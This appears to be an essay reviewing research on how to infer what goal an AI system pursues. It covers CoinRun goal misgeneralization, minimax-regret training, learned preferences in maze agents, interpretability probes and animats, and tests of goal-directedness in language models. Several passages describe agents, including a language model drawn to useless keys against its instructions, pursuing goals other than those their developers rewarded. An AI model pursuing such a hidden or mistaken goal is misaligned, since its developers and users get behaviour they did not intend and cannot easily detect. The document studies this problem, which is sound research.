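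Turning a thermostat's dial changes its policy. If the dial sets the reward and not the planner, this rules out a planner that returns the same policy for every reward. It doesn't rule out a reversed planner with a reversed reward, because that pair responds to the dial in the same way as the original pair. The choice between the two pairs doesn't affect predictions of the thermostat's behavior, but it matters to anyone trying to help a person get what they want, because a helper who mistook the reversed reward for the real one would bring about what the person was trying to avoid.

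### CoinRun

Even if we assume a system pursues its goal well, we cannot distinguish between two goals that always coincided in the past. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

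In these levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave alike, so no number of recorded games could distinguish them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the end and then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

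The agent's score alone would have been a poor guide to whether it was trying to get the coin. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Most of the coins were on the way to the right-hand wall, and the agent's small advantage could come from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against that wall with the coin just behind it.

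"Reach the end" could mean that the agent is trying to move right or that it is trying to reach the wall the coin used to be next to. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the interpretation that it was trying to move right.

However, another part of the same trained system fits the second interpretation better. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept going. Someone looking for the agent's goal inside the system would naturally start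 with the critic, because it estimates value, and would find a goal that the agent doesn't pursue.

Langosco and colleagues also applied the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares agents with devices, to a small grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent both to a policy that went to the goal's old position and to one that followed the goal to its new position. Only a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed scored low, at about 7%. The method therefore detected that the first policy had a goal, even though it was the wrong one.

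### Separating the goals during training

If the coin is sometimes away from the end of the level during training, running to the end no longer always earns the full reward. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at seeking the coin when only 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to seek them anywhere.

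It is somewhat surprising that so few examples are enough, because an agent could ignore them and lose little reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the reward available in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, the trained agent can still have the wrong goal. With 2% of levels changed, an agent that never looks for the coin loses at most 0.02 on average. The theorem describes only which agents this stopping rule permits, and the CoinRun agents show that training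 can produce a better one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimise their greatest regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there. During training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where regret is largest. If the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect policy has no regret in any level. A policy whose greatest regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture it meets after training. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

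This solution requires developers to create levels that separate the goals and to reward the right behaviour in them. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person looked at a typical image for each candidate and chose the one for getting the coin. After further training on that candidate, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

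The algorithm is proprietary, so these results are hard to check. But the design fits the argument about normative assumptions, which Armstrong also co-wrote. Images of the new levels could help show which goals were possible, but a person still had to say which one was right.

### Preferences that outlast their training

Developers can't separate every pair of goals in advance, so it would help to know which goal a network is likely to learn when several fit its training. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it relied more on colour than on shape, although nothing in its training had favoured either.

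In a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency, with shape generally mattering more than colour and crosses mattering most of all. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object, and the other 96 learned to reach one and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so such preferences probably depend on details that a developer may not think to check.

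The agents' choices were nonetheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairings to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pairing. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases. Training had not required this consistency, since no agent had ever been rewarded for choosing between two goals.

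Agents that had learned to reach one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring valued red more, and the ring's shape less, than if the cross had been a different colour. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences significantly. Two agents that have just learned the same task can therefore have different goals, and their training records are evidence of what those goals are. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training record alone, though so far they have tested it only on agents of this kind.

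### Looking inside

Looking inside a system can sometimes settle a question that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has such a good hand that only one pair of cards could beat it. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to hold that pair, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does hold it.

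If Alice were a program, we could read her code to tell which goal she has. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above a half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below a half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains and ordinary neural networks have no such labels.

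Some policies are easier to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of simple rules that a person can follow. During training, the goal square was always in the top right corner of a grid. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had solved only this layout and had not learned the general goal, and so to predict that it would fail if the goal moved. The agent did get stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the obstacles. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of capability, not goal misgeneralization.

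In most networks, investigators have to work out what the internal states mean, usually by looking for correlations with the environment. Albantakis examined whether such correlations are enough in her essay on animats, small artificial organisms that evolve in a computer. Blocks fall one at a time through a simple world, drifting left or right, and an animat has to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each animat has two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. Fifty separate populations began without any connections and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen evolved animats that never made a mistake.

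Six of the thirteen had recurrent connections, which let signals return to elements they had already passed through. Others had only one-way connections from sensors to motors. Both kinds solved the task perfectly, despite having quite different causal structures.

Albantakis's measure of representation, which leaves out whatever the sensors already show, is

R = H(E : M | S)

Here E is the environment, M the internal states and S the present state of the sensors. R rises on average as animats evolve, which suggests that representing the environment helps them. But R stays small, and even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task. So a network can apparently pursue a goal well while storing very little about the world.

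A high value of R would not show that the network used the information, and the value also depends on the investigator's choice of which environmental features E includes. Albantakis concludes that correlations between internal and external states are not enough to establish whether a goal means anything to the system itself.

Her alternative comes from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. An investigator puts the network into each possible state equally often and measures how strongly the present state of each part limits what the states before and after can be. A quantity called Φ measures, roughly, how much of this information would be lost by cutting the network at its weakest point. In a network with only one-way connections, Φ is zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. In one of the recurrent animats, two hidden elements affect each other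 and have a positive Φ. Albantakis regards them as a single entity with its own boundary, and she thinks a system needs such a boundary before it can have goals of its own.

One can accept her criticism of correlations without accepting this alternative. She says that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle do any task, so a positive Φ isn't necessary for any particular behaviour. A simple thermostat, whose signals run one way from sensor to switch to furnace, would have a Φ of zero, although most cybernetic definitions count it as goal-directed. Φ also doesn't identify the goal. Swapping the wires to an animat's two motors would send it the wrong way but leave the Φ of its hidden elements unchanged. Animats evolved more integrated networks in a harder task that needed more memory, which is evidence that integration is useful, but not that having a goal requires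 it.

### Information that a network contains and information it uses

Albantakis's doubts about correlation also apply to probes, which read facts from a network's activations, the numbers its units take while it runs. Suppose four units in a network each record which side of a corridor the cheese is on. The first three vote on which way to go, but the fourth's output isn't connected to anything. A probe could read the cheese's side from the fourth unit even though that unit has no effect on which way the network goes.

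A probe could read the cheese's position perfectly from any of the four units. Changing the fourth unit would have no effect, because the network doesn't use it. Changing only one of the first three would have no effect either, because the network follows the majority of the three. The mouse turns the wrong way only if the experimenter changes at least two of them. So neither a successful probe nor a single intervention that has no effect is enough to determine whether a network uses the information.

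A network can also use information about something without having it as a goal. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is.

Several studies have nonetheless found internal representations that affect behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite a language model that was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and had an internal representation of the board that influenced its predictions. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They used probes to find what appeared to be plans inside the network, and when they altered those plans, its behaviour changed too. This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the plans guide the moves. But it can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same plan,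 which is the problem CoinRun illustrates.

### Language models

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, tried to distinguish models that lack a goal from models that lack the ability to achieve it. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method is to measure a model's abilities that a task requires, calculate the best that an agent with those abilities could do, and compare this with what the model actually does. For example, if a model completes each of a task's three steps 90% of the time when given that step alone, it should complete the whole task about 73% of the time. A model that completes it 70% of the time is using nearly all of its ability, but one that completes it 40% of the time may not be fully pursuing the goal.

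Arghal and colleagues report that, by this measure, goal-directedness differed from performance and carried over from one task to another. But a low score might only mean that the model has some other goal, or that it lacks an ability nobody measured, such as keeping track of a long task.

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B for competing goals by adding keys to some of the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Langosco and colleagues had found similar behaviour in a game that rewarded agents for opening chests, where agents trained with scarce keys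 kept collecting them even when there were more than they could use. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the language model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions.

The best probe identified about 70% of the squares in a maze correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. This shows that the model had encoded where the goal was, but that information was in the prompt, and a model that was not directed at reaching the goal square might encode its position too.

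Arghal and colleagues therefore also compared the model's moves with the map the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the recovered map. They take this as evidence that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the maze and not from lacking the goal. That may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without comparing it to the result for a randomly placed goal, which in an open grid would make any given move correct nearly half the time. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the recovered map did.

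Finally, they tried to change the model's behaviour by changing its activations. They paired small mazes that differed in the goal or the starting point, so that no move was correct in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even though probes could read the goal's position from single layers. Copying every layer at once did change it. In a control where both mazes had the same correct move, copying left the model's move unchanged all 144 times.

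Arghal and colleagues infer that the information is spread across layers, much as the votes in the made-up network are spread across units. But copying every layer at the part of the text that describes the maze is almost the same as giving the model the other maze, so it isn't surprising that the move changed. A more informative experiment would alter only the model's internal record of where the goal is and check whether the model heads for the new position. Arghal and colleagues have not yet found an intervention precise enough to do this.
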